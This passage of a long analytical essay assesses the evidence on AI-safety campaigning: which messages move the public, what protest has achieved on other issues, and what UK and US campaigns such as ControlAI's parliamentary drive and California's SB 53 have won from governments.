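Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages might move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 American adults about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

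Each message appeared about 3,500 times and scored well if people chose it as the best of the four more often than as the worst. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well and were about equally effective. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds put it fourth of six.

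One bad message could lower the average for a whole theme. In one of the mental health messages, a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, which means people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. Three messages are therefore weak evidence for judging every way of talking about extinction.

The method also guarantees that some theme comes last, so existential risk could have finished bottom even if all 18 messages would have persuaded a third of the public to sign a petition. Nobody in the survey had to act, so the scores measure what people thought would motivate them, which may differ from what actually does.

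Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 is stronger evidence, because participants had a chance to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act, which scored 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

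In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects look for donors, Social Change Lab planned to study eight groups of readers and measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The proposal doesn't explain how to combine these measures into one score, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scaled the others in proportion. On that scale, a score of 14 would mean that reading about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of reading about environmental harm.

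A score of 14 would mean that the extinction text raised readers' willingness to act 14% as much as the environmental text did, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. Suppose people rated their willingness out of seven, and those who read about no harm averaged 3.00. Extinction would score 14 if readers of the environmental text averaged 3.50 and readers of the extinction text 3.07. It would also score 14 if the averages were 3.05 and 3.007, and no campaign would notice increases that small. The index compares the harms with each other but doesn't show how much any of them raised willingness to act.

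Chance could also explain some of the differences. If the trial kept the eight groups from the proposal, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups that size could easily differ by five percentage points even if the texts were equally persuasive. The total number of signatures is encouraging for campaigners, but signing a petition at the end of a survey takes seconds and doesn't show which text persuaded the signer.

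The two experiments had similar results for extinction messages but seemingly conflicting results for job messages, which did best in America but came well behind the environment in Britain. This is partly because the American experiment didn't test environmental messages. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected their fear of unemployment with politics.

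Feeling threatened by AI doesn't reliably lead people to act. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but that environmental harm did most to make them willing to act. Organisers who base their slogans on what the public fears most might therefore choose issues that are less effective at motivating people.

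### Why does extinction move so few people?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological causes: people avoid thinking about death, they grasp exponential growth poorly, and they struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to AI.

The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their existing beliefs. Someone who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone would then dismiss the warning to protect herself. This is the weakest of the three explanations. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in many laboratories and found no effect. Trippenbach's own results also fit it badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction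 did better than messages about existential risk. In the focus groups, thinking about death evidently didn't put people off the subject when they talked about children. They kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

Most people far underestimate exponential growth, such as the roughly thousandfold increase over five years in something that doubles every six months. Psychologists have shown this repeatedly since the 1970s, including with highly educated people. The link to AI campaigns is much more speculative. A person who can't picture the growth can still think AI is moving too fast, as most Americans do. Warnings about mass unemployment did best of all, even though they also depend on AI continuing to improve.

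A lack of personal connection fits the evidence better, since few political issues are more personal than jobs. But messages about children ranked second among people without children, so personal relevance can't be the whole explanation. The lack of an example may be a bigger problem for extinction.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* supports this. In July and August 2026, the research firm held two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of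 the hack, and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering, although presumably few of them had any personal connection with Hugging Face.

Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, but the findings are still relevant to campaigners who rely on quoting worried executives. First-round participants also supported all six safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A group that wants testing and incident reporting may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. PauseAI would find it harder to avoid that argument, because a global halt is hard to justify by a smaller risk.

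The sense of powerlessness that John Sherman wants campaigners to overcome may matter as much as any of the three causes Trippenbach lists. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, most Americans expected superhuman AI to arrive despite wanting strong safeguards. Research on climate change also suggests that powerlessness matters. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans. A message about extinction might work better if it came with a believable way to prevent it.

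The best test would measure behaviour outside a survey. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to compare urgent instructions with polite invitations in advertisements shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. As the title suggests, they recommend instructions. An AI group could use the same method to compare an advertisement about jobs with one about extinction, then count how many people each brought to a meeting.

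### Did fear of losing control collapse?

Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors write that polls, including Seismic's own, show concern about losing control of AI "holding steady" at around 60%. But at least one campaigner has cited Seismic as showing that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a fall would be bad news for groups like PauseAI, because it would mean the public grew calmer while they were raising the alarm.

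The steady figure is more credible. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a two-year fall has to come from comparing it with an earlier poll, whose questions may well have been different. Many more people say they are concerned about something when asked about it directly than pick it from a list of worries. Trippenbach and colleagues also had good reason to report a collapse, since it would have been strong evidence for their argument that warnings of extinction fail. Their 60% is rough, because it also draws on different polls, and they mention other surveys in which concern about AI fell. It supports saying that there was no clear change, but not that exactly 60% of people were worried throughout.

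### Has autumn 2026 changed the picture?

Both message experiments took place before the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. So far, these events seem to have changed general opinion very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as the 64% in the Associated Press poll of late September. Pew allowed people to answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, its figure would be 75%, so the share could even have fallen by September. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Differences between pollsters probably explain more of this variation than the news does.

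Quinnipiac avoided this problem by asking the same question twice. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

Rutgers found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. A Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor found that nearly four in ten now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The rise in anger may matter most to organisers, because angry people are generally more willing to protest than anxious ones.

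Action increased in September, when tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days of Coxon's warning, which was explicitly about extinction. This counts somewhat against Trippenbach and colleagues, who suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. But even 50,000 people would be less than 0.1% of British adults. Extinction can be the least persuasive message for the average person and still recruit more activists in a week than PauseAI had found in three years, because the experiments measure average responses and a movement grows from the few people who respond most strongly.

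The order of the harms may also have changed. News affected people's answers even during Social Change Lab's trial, when anger about child safety rose in the week of the heaviest coverage of fake nude images that users had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The hack and the resignation could have raised anger about extinction in the same way. Repeating the trial with one group reading about extinction in the abstract and another reading about it alongside the Hugging Face hack would show whether the message had been failing because it lacked an example.

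## What protest has achieved on other issues

Protests are largest when the public is already alarmed, which makes it hard to tell what they achieve. If 10,000 people marched against AI next spring and Parliament passed an AI law in the autumn, the march might have persuaded MPs, but whatever prompted it, such as another hack, might have persuaded them anyway. Comparing towns with big and small protests doesn't help much, because people protest most where their neighbours already agree with them. Researchers need something that changes the size of a protest but has nothing to do with local opinion, and several have used rain.

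### Rain as a natural experiment

The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, estimated the effect of these rallies in four steps:

1. They compared counties that had a similar chance of rain in April, some of which happened to be wet on the day and some dry.
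2. Rain roughly halved the crowds. It cut the share of the population that protested by 0.082 percentage points.
3. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points lower in the wet counties.
4. If rain affected votes only by shrinking the rallies, those missing protesters explain the missing votes. Since 1.04 divided by 0.082 is about 12.7, each missing protester cost the Republicans 12 or 13 votes.

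The rallies seem to have built local organisations that kept working afterwards, which may help explain an effect as large as a dozen votes per protester. Counties where the first rallies stayed dry had more Tea Party organisers a year later, and their 2010 rallies were about twice as large as they would have been had it rained on the first ones. Members of Congress from dry districts also cast roughly one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that a conservative lobby group used to rate them.

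The national total is harder to believe. Madestam and colleagues calculate that the rallies brought the Republicans 3.2 million to 5.8 million extra votes, though they warn that the extrapolation is uncertain. The top estimate would mean that one day of rallies produced the party's entire national lead that year, which was about 5.8 million votes.

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, applied the same method to the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. In counties that were at least 90% white, he used rainfall in the following week to predict where violent protests happened. He found that these protests cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote that November by between 5.6 and 7.9 percentage points. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about three-quarters of the time.

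Wasow's more encouraging result is that Democrats gained between 1.6% and 2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. He explained in Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism* that he compared each county with itself over three elections, and with similar counties that had no protests. This method doesn't rely on rainfall, so activists may still have chosen to march where voters were already moving their way.

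His evidence on salience is more useful to AI campaigners because their issue lacks it. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, as protests spread. Non-violent protests on one day also helped predict the next day's front pages and speeches in Congress. But the political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics in the 1960s was very different from today's, and the politics of AI differs from it even more.

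Using rain to estimate how protests affect votes assumes that rain affects votes only through protests. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 other ways that weather might affect the outcomes researchers measure. According to Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science, Mellon concludes that these other effects are often strong enough to overturn published results. The objection is most serious when the weather and the outcome are close together in time, as in studies of rain on election day. It is hard to think of a way, other than through protests, that rain on one Wednesday in April 2009 could have changed votes nineteen months later.

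Coincidence is a bigger worry. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent tests. If it had rained mainly in the north-east, and Republicans did badly there in 2010 for unrelated reasons, the rain would wrongly appear to have caused their poor results. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that standard tests could detect nonexistent effects in up to 99% of cases. Madestam and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with rainfall on hundreds of other days, when there were no rallies, and almost none produced an effect as large.

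### Adding the studies together

Social Change Lab reviewed the evidence and concluded that protest can work. A reader of its report *Protest movements* objected that the group judged each claim partly by how many studies supported it. A thousand studies of something useless would produce about 50 positive results by chance.

In *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens rechecked the evidence and kept only the natural experiments that measured real-world results, which left five studies.

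| Protest | Finding | How Dickens treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 18.8 points for each 1% of the population protesting | Includes it in the pooled estimate |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates up 9.6 points for each 1% protesting | Includes it, with less confidence, because rain alone didn't predict turnout and the researchers had to combine several kinds of weather |
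| Earth Day, 1970 | More support for environmental spending years later, and fewer birth defects, where the day was dry | Rates it highly, but it has no figure for votes per protester |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 3.3 points for each 1% protesting | Excludes it, because rain in the weeks before the protests also "predicted" votes |
| Riots of April 1968 | Democratic vote share down among white voters | Counts it separately, as evidence that violence backfires |

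Dickens pooled only two studies to estimate that vote share rises by about 12 percentage points for each 1% of the population that protests, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 20 points. Because journals tend to publish positive results, he tested what would happen if two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished. The estimate fell to 6.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero. He remains 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

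All five studies concern very large, nationwide American protests, mostly for causes that already had millions of supporters. Most measure votes or opinions. The Tea Party study did find a change in how members of Congress voted, so Dickens's claim that none of the five tested whether protest influences policy is too pessimistic.

The evidence from many protests taken together is much less encouraging. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) tracked opinion before and after protests across the country and compared places with more and less protest. People searched and posted about the protests a great deal, but their political views and votes hardly changed. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd, which shifted views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats. A later version of the paper,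 *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, identifies 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment.

The only protests that Gethin and Pons found effective are the ones Dickens excluded as unreliable. The period they studied also includes the Women's March, which Dickens counts as a success. The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. It may also matter that most Americans had settled views on guns and immigration long before 2017, while the Tea Party rallies launched a new movement. AI looks more like a new issue, since neither party is closely identified with it yet. This gives some hope, but Gethin and Pons's results are a better guide to what an average protest achieves.

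Even Dickens's estimate implies that crowds of the present size would have very little effect. If 1,000 people marched in London, a city of about nine million, they would be 0.011% of the population, and multiplying that by 12 gives a shift of 0.13 percentage points in the vote. The Tea Party's supporters also had a party to vote for, whereas neither American party has won much trust on AI.

### Toppling a government is different

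A correspondent quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) said that the clear cases of protest changing things come from dictatorships, such as those of Eastern Europe in 1989, and that there are fewer in democracies. The most famous statistics about protest come largely from similar struggles. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Non-violent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. Wasow cites these figures to support his own argument.

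Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took an active part at its peak. Activists turned this into a target. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, at least 2,400 times as many as joined PauseAI UK's largest march. Few campaigns have grown that large, and Chenoweth has since identified two that did and still failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. A campaign that can bring out that many people has usually won over much of the country already, so the turnout may be a sign of approaching victory more than its cause.

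Dictators often fall because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying them, but elected governments can usually wait for a crowd to go home. At least 750,000 people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion the next month. Governments would also have to keep enforcing a pause for years after the protests ended. A strike by engineers at the frontier AI companies would be the nearest equivalent to soldiers refusing orders, and it would need far fewer than 2.4 million people.

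### Technologies that people refused

Campaigns against particular technologies have had aims closer to those of AI campaigners. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) surveyed such campaigns in reply to Mustafa Suleyman's argument that useful technologies always spread. For each campaign, he estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the result. For example, an estimate of 30 percentage points might mean that a ban had a 70% chance with the protests and would have had a 40% chance without them.

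The conclusions in Harrison's survey are informed guesses. Harrison, who has joined AI protests, spent two to four hours on most cases and says he may have missed important causes. He also chose cases where protest might have mattered, so the survey is evidence that refusal is possible but not of how often it happens. In France, around 60,000 people marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, but the country still went on to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

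**Genetically modified crops** are the case Harrison studied most closely. Campaigners wanted them out of Europe's fields and shops. The protests were small, and some were just a few people in costume or a group pulling up a test field at night. But opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 51% to 81% in Greece. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients in 1998. Several governments then refused to approve any new modified crops, and the European Union authorised none between late 1998 and 2004. Harrison credits protest with 30 to 50 points of this.

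Conditions in Europe probably also helped the campaigners. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, and many Europeans stopped trusting officials about food. Green parties soon joined the governments of France and Germany. Shoppers also gave up almost nothing by refusing the crops, because the benefits went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Americans ate the same crops from the same companies with little complaint, which suggests that conditions in Europe mattered at least as much as the campaigners' skill. Harrison's estimate seems reasonable if it means that campaigners turned a general distrust of food into a refusal of these crops, but too high if it means they created the distrust.

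The success of campaigns against genetically modified crops doesn't show that the campaigners were right. Major scientific reviews have since found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

**The nuclear freeze campaign** was far larger. Starting in 1980, it called on the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its petitions gathered several million signatures, voters in nine states backed it in referendums, and about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

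The nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze, but President Reagan did change his tone. He had suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, and he later told the protesters he was on their side. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons. Harrison gives the campaign 20 to 40 points of credit for Reagan's shift and 5 to 15 for the treaties.

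The lower figure for the treaties makes sense, because the strongest rival explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 with a failing economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. Reagan had also long been horrified by nuclear war, and he had little electoral reason to give way, since he won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze. Reagan's admirers argue that new American missiles in Europe, which the peace movement opposed, forced the Soviets to negotiate. The campaign probably made it easier for Reagan, who already disliked nuclear weapons, to negotiate once Gorbachev was willing.

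Harrison's other cases follow a similar pattern, in which protest was one cause among several.

| Case | Campaign | Result | Harrison's estimate | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Closure of all plants; decades of protest, with mass demonstrations in 2011 | Phase-out between 2011 and 2023 | 10–30 points | The Fukushima disaster; the Greens' strength in state elections |
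| CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | Bans and consumer boycotts, led by environmental groups | US restrictions in the late 1970s; stricter global rules from 1990 | 5–25 points for the national bans, 1–10 for the global rules | Scientists advising governments; discovery of the ozone hole; profitable substitutes |
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Abandonment of the programme; grassroots groups | Programme ended in 1968 | 1–15 points | Cost; doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone |
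| Kazakhstan's nuclear weapons | An end to nuclear testing; a national movement led by a poet | 11 of 18 tests cancelled in 1989; weapons given up by 1995 | 5–15 points for giving up the weapons | American money and diplomacy |
| Harvard's test of equipment for dimming sunlight | Cancellation; an open letter from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council | Test put on hold about a month later | 30–60 points | A university is easier to embarrass than a company |

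Protest seems to have mattered most where one institution could say no by itself and had little to lose by doing so. Harrison's lowest estimates of protest's influence are for the global rules on CFCs and for giving up nuclear weapons.

### Would any of this carry over to AI?

Europeans could refuse genetically modified crops on their own. American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of them, but that did little harm to a French shopper who didn't want to eat them. If Europe alone refused to build superintelligence, Europeans would still be exposed to whatever American or Chinese companies built.

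The agreement on CFCs shows that countries can jointly restrict a technology. But the United States expected the restrictions to bring it about $3.5 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country joined in. The chemical company DuPont also had substitutes for CFCs to sell. A government that shared PauseAI's view of the danger would have a similar reason to stop its own companies whatever its rivals did, but a government that thinks the danger is small and the potential gains enormous would not.

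Great-power rivalry makes agreement even harder. Sweden and Kazakhstan gave up weapons that were expensive and of doubtful use to a small country, so their decisions are weak evidence of how the United States or China would treat a technology that each hopes will put it ahead. The 1987 treaty is better evidence, because two hostile superpowers signed it and let inspectors watch them destroy more than 2,600 missiles, but each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A pause on frontier AI would require a larger concession, since both sides would have to stop advancing altogether in the field they considered most important.

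One of Harrison's reasons for optimism no longer holds. In 2023 he thought biotechnology companies had probably outspent the AI industry on lobbying, yet activists had beaten them. Those companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, raised that much in about eight months. OpenAI was worth about $30 billion when Harrison wrote, roughly a thirtieth of Anthropic's value in May 2026. Companies with a lot of money at stake can still lose, and German energy companies lost plant extensions worth around €73 billion in extra profits. But they were defending existing power stations in one country, while AI investors are betting on a technology they expect to transform the whole economy.

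Most of these campaigns also took longer than AI campaigners think they have. Germany closed its last reactors about half a century after the first big protests against them. The freeze campaign began seven years before the first treaty. Only the European campaign against modified crops was fast enough for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, taking about three years to get from widespread indifference to a halt on the crops.

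AI campaigners may not need public opinion to move as far as it did in France over genetically modified crops. About 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, close to the 65% of French people who opposed modified crops in 1999, although wanting slower development is a milder view than opposition. But the French campaigners also had sympathetic ministers and a government that could block approvals without US or Chinese agreement.

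## What campaigns have won from governments

AI campaigners have found sympathetic politicians too, though few of them are ministers. A list of sympathisers says little about what a campaign has won, so it helps to place each result on a ladder according to how close it comes to changing what companies may do:

1. **Attention.** Legislators discuss the danger.
2. **A statement.** A politician publicly takes the campaign's side.
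3. **A bill.** A legislator introduces a text that would do what campaigners want.
4. **A law.** The legislature passes the bill and it takes effect.
5. **A law enforced.** A regulator or court makes a company do something it would otherwise have refused to do.

The ladder is only a rough guide, because a prime minister's statement can matter more than a backbencher's bill with no chance of passing. It also shows how far a policy has advanced, but not who was responsible.

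### The moratorium that failed

One of the campaigners' best-known victories was blocking someone else's proposed law, so it isn't on the ladder. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the clause so that states regulating AI would lose some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

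Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the clause, along with child safety groups and musicians in Nashville. Tennessee had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, didn't want to lose it. She agreed a five-year version of the clause with Cruz, then withdrew from the deal a day later and proposed removing the clause. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, had been attacking the clause on his show.

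Leicht credits popular opposition, which he thinks reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn. He writes that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's, and thinks its smaller role protected the callers from charges of astroturfing. His ranking is plausible because Republicans controlled the Senate, and a Republican senator has much more to fear from a broadcaster whose listeners vote in her primary than from a group whose protests drew a few dozen people.

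Bannon may deserve less credit than Leicht gives him, though. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would have objected without public pressure. Senators also felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the clause's supporters had little to gain by voting for it and losing, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The episode fits Pepper Culpepper's finding that business does best when the public isn't paying attention, since the clause got through the House unnoticed and fell once people objected. It is good evidence that public anger can block an AI policy, but much weaker evidence that fear of extinction can, because that fear hardly featured in the argument. The victory also needs defending, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

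### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI had the harder aim of getting politicians to endorse an unfamiliar claim. It began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. lgonza and a co-author found that 125 politicians had signed its statement by 5 May 2026, with about three ControlAI staff working on Parliament. The statement cites experts' warnings of extinction, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to regulate the most powerful systems.

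The signatures came from more than 160 meetings and some direct approaches. Of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. This high rate excludes politicians who ignored the email or declined to meet, and they were probably harder to persuade.

Of the 125 lawmakers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI therefore had the support of about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

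lgonza and the co-author compared this record with eight other British campaigns. Two of them recruited other kinds of supporter: Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The table shows ControlAI and the six that recruited parliamentarians, with the average number recruited each year.

| Campaign and starting year | Parliamentarians | Time | Per year | Main method |
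|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Private briefings |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law), 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Mass letter-writing |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum), 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Public pressure, local referendums |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature law), 2020 | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | Pressure from constituents |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against climate policies), 2022 | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | Open letters by MPs |
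| Results UK, 1986 | Over 375 | 40 years | 9 | Events and support for parliamentary groups |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Networking within one party |

ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, far fewer than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. It looks very efficient on its overall total, especially since the Big Ask had at least 120 staff, but that total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures.

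The commitments also differ. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that an MP risks almost nothing by signing. ControlAI's supporters put their names to a claim that many colleagues would find strange. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The People's Pledge, by contrast, campaigned for a referendum that 61% of the public already wanted.

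lgonza and the co-author therefore rate ControlAI's request as a difficult one. For Labour MPs it was easier than they suggest. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and ControlAI's statement asks the government to keep that promise.

The comparison isn't independent of ControlAI. Both of its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that donors should give it more money. They disclose all of this and invite criticism. Anyone can check the names on the page for ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but the writers chose the comparators and rated difficulty using their own judgement.

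Signatures are also only the second step of the ladder, and the Big Ask got much further. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI's campaign is two years old, and no government bill has followed. The comparison supports private briefings as a way to collect signatures with few resources, but the clearest example in it of a campaign winning a law is a mass movement. That is a single case, and by 2005 most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

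The public did little to win ControlAI its 125 signatures from politicians. The group's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and a co-author credit with five to ten of the signatures. About half the Westminster signatories sit in the Lords and never face an election, so fear of losing votes can't explain why those members signed.

### From signatures to a bill

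Some signatories also took other action. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed amendment NC12 to the government's cyber security bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

NC12 would have let ministers order a data centre or an AI system to shut down in an emergency. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the equipment for a shutdown and practise using it.

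Computer Weekly noted that the government had not endorsed the idea. MPs debated the bill on 16 June, and a summary by Valerie Vaz MP shows that they voted on three amendments. The bill cleared the Commons without a vote on NC12.

In September Sobel introduced a bill of his own. ControlAI drew it up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, because they get little parliamentary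 time.

ControlAI's recruitment of supporters seems to have slowed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025, after a year of work. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives more than 110 for January. The total reached 125 in May, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave it as "more than 125" at the end of July. The easiest recruits had probably signed first, although the July figure may be an old one that a journalist repeated.

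The campaign also depends heavily on Sobel, who proposed the amendment and the bill and chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation and a single AI regulator. Other MPs agreed to the committee's report, so it carries more weight than Sobel's opinion alone, but these three successes are less independent than they look. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who also signed ControlAI's statement, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, for 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), though such debates cannot oblige the government to do anything.

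Ministers were still resisting a law in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer Breese quotes said this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their books without permission, but that doesn't amount to a ban on building superintelligence.

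Burnham went further on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles he wants other countries to adopt, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The statement is the most important one that people worried about losing control of AI have obtained from a British government. But it promised no ban and no AI bill, so the campaign still relies on a backbench bill for legislation in Britain.

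### State laws

American states have gone further and passed laws, though with much weaker provisions. In 2024, more than a hundred Hollywood figures and the actors' union urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, but he vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, drew on their report for a milder one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

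SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. These are real gains, because before 2026 a company could ignore its own safety plan without breaking the law.

Passing SB 53 meant giving up everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Fines for the worst violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would be $20 million and then $60 million.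 SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

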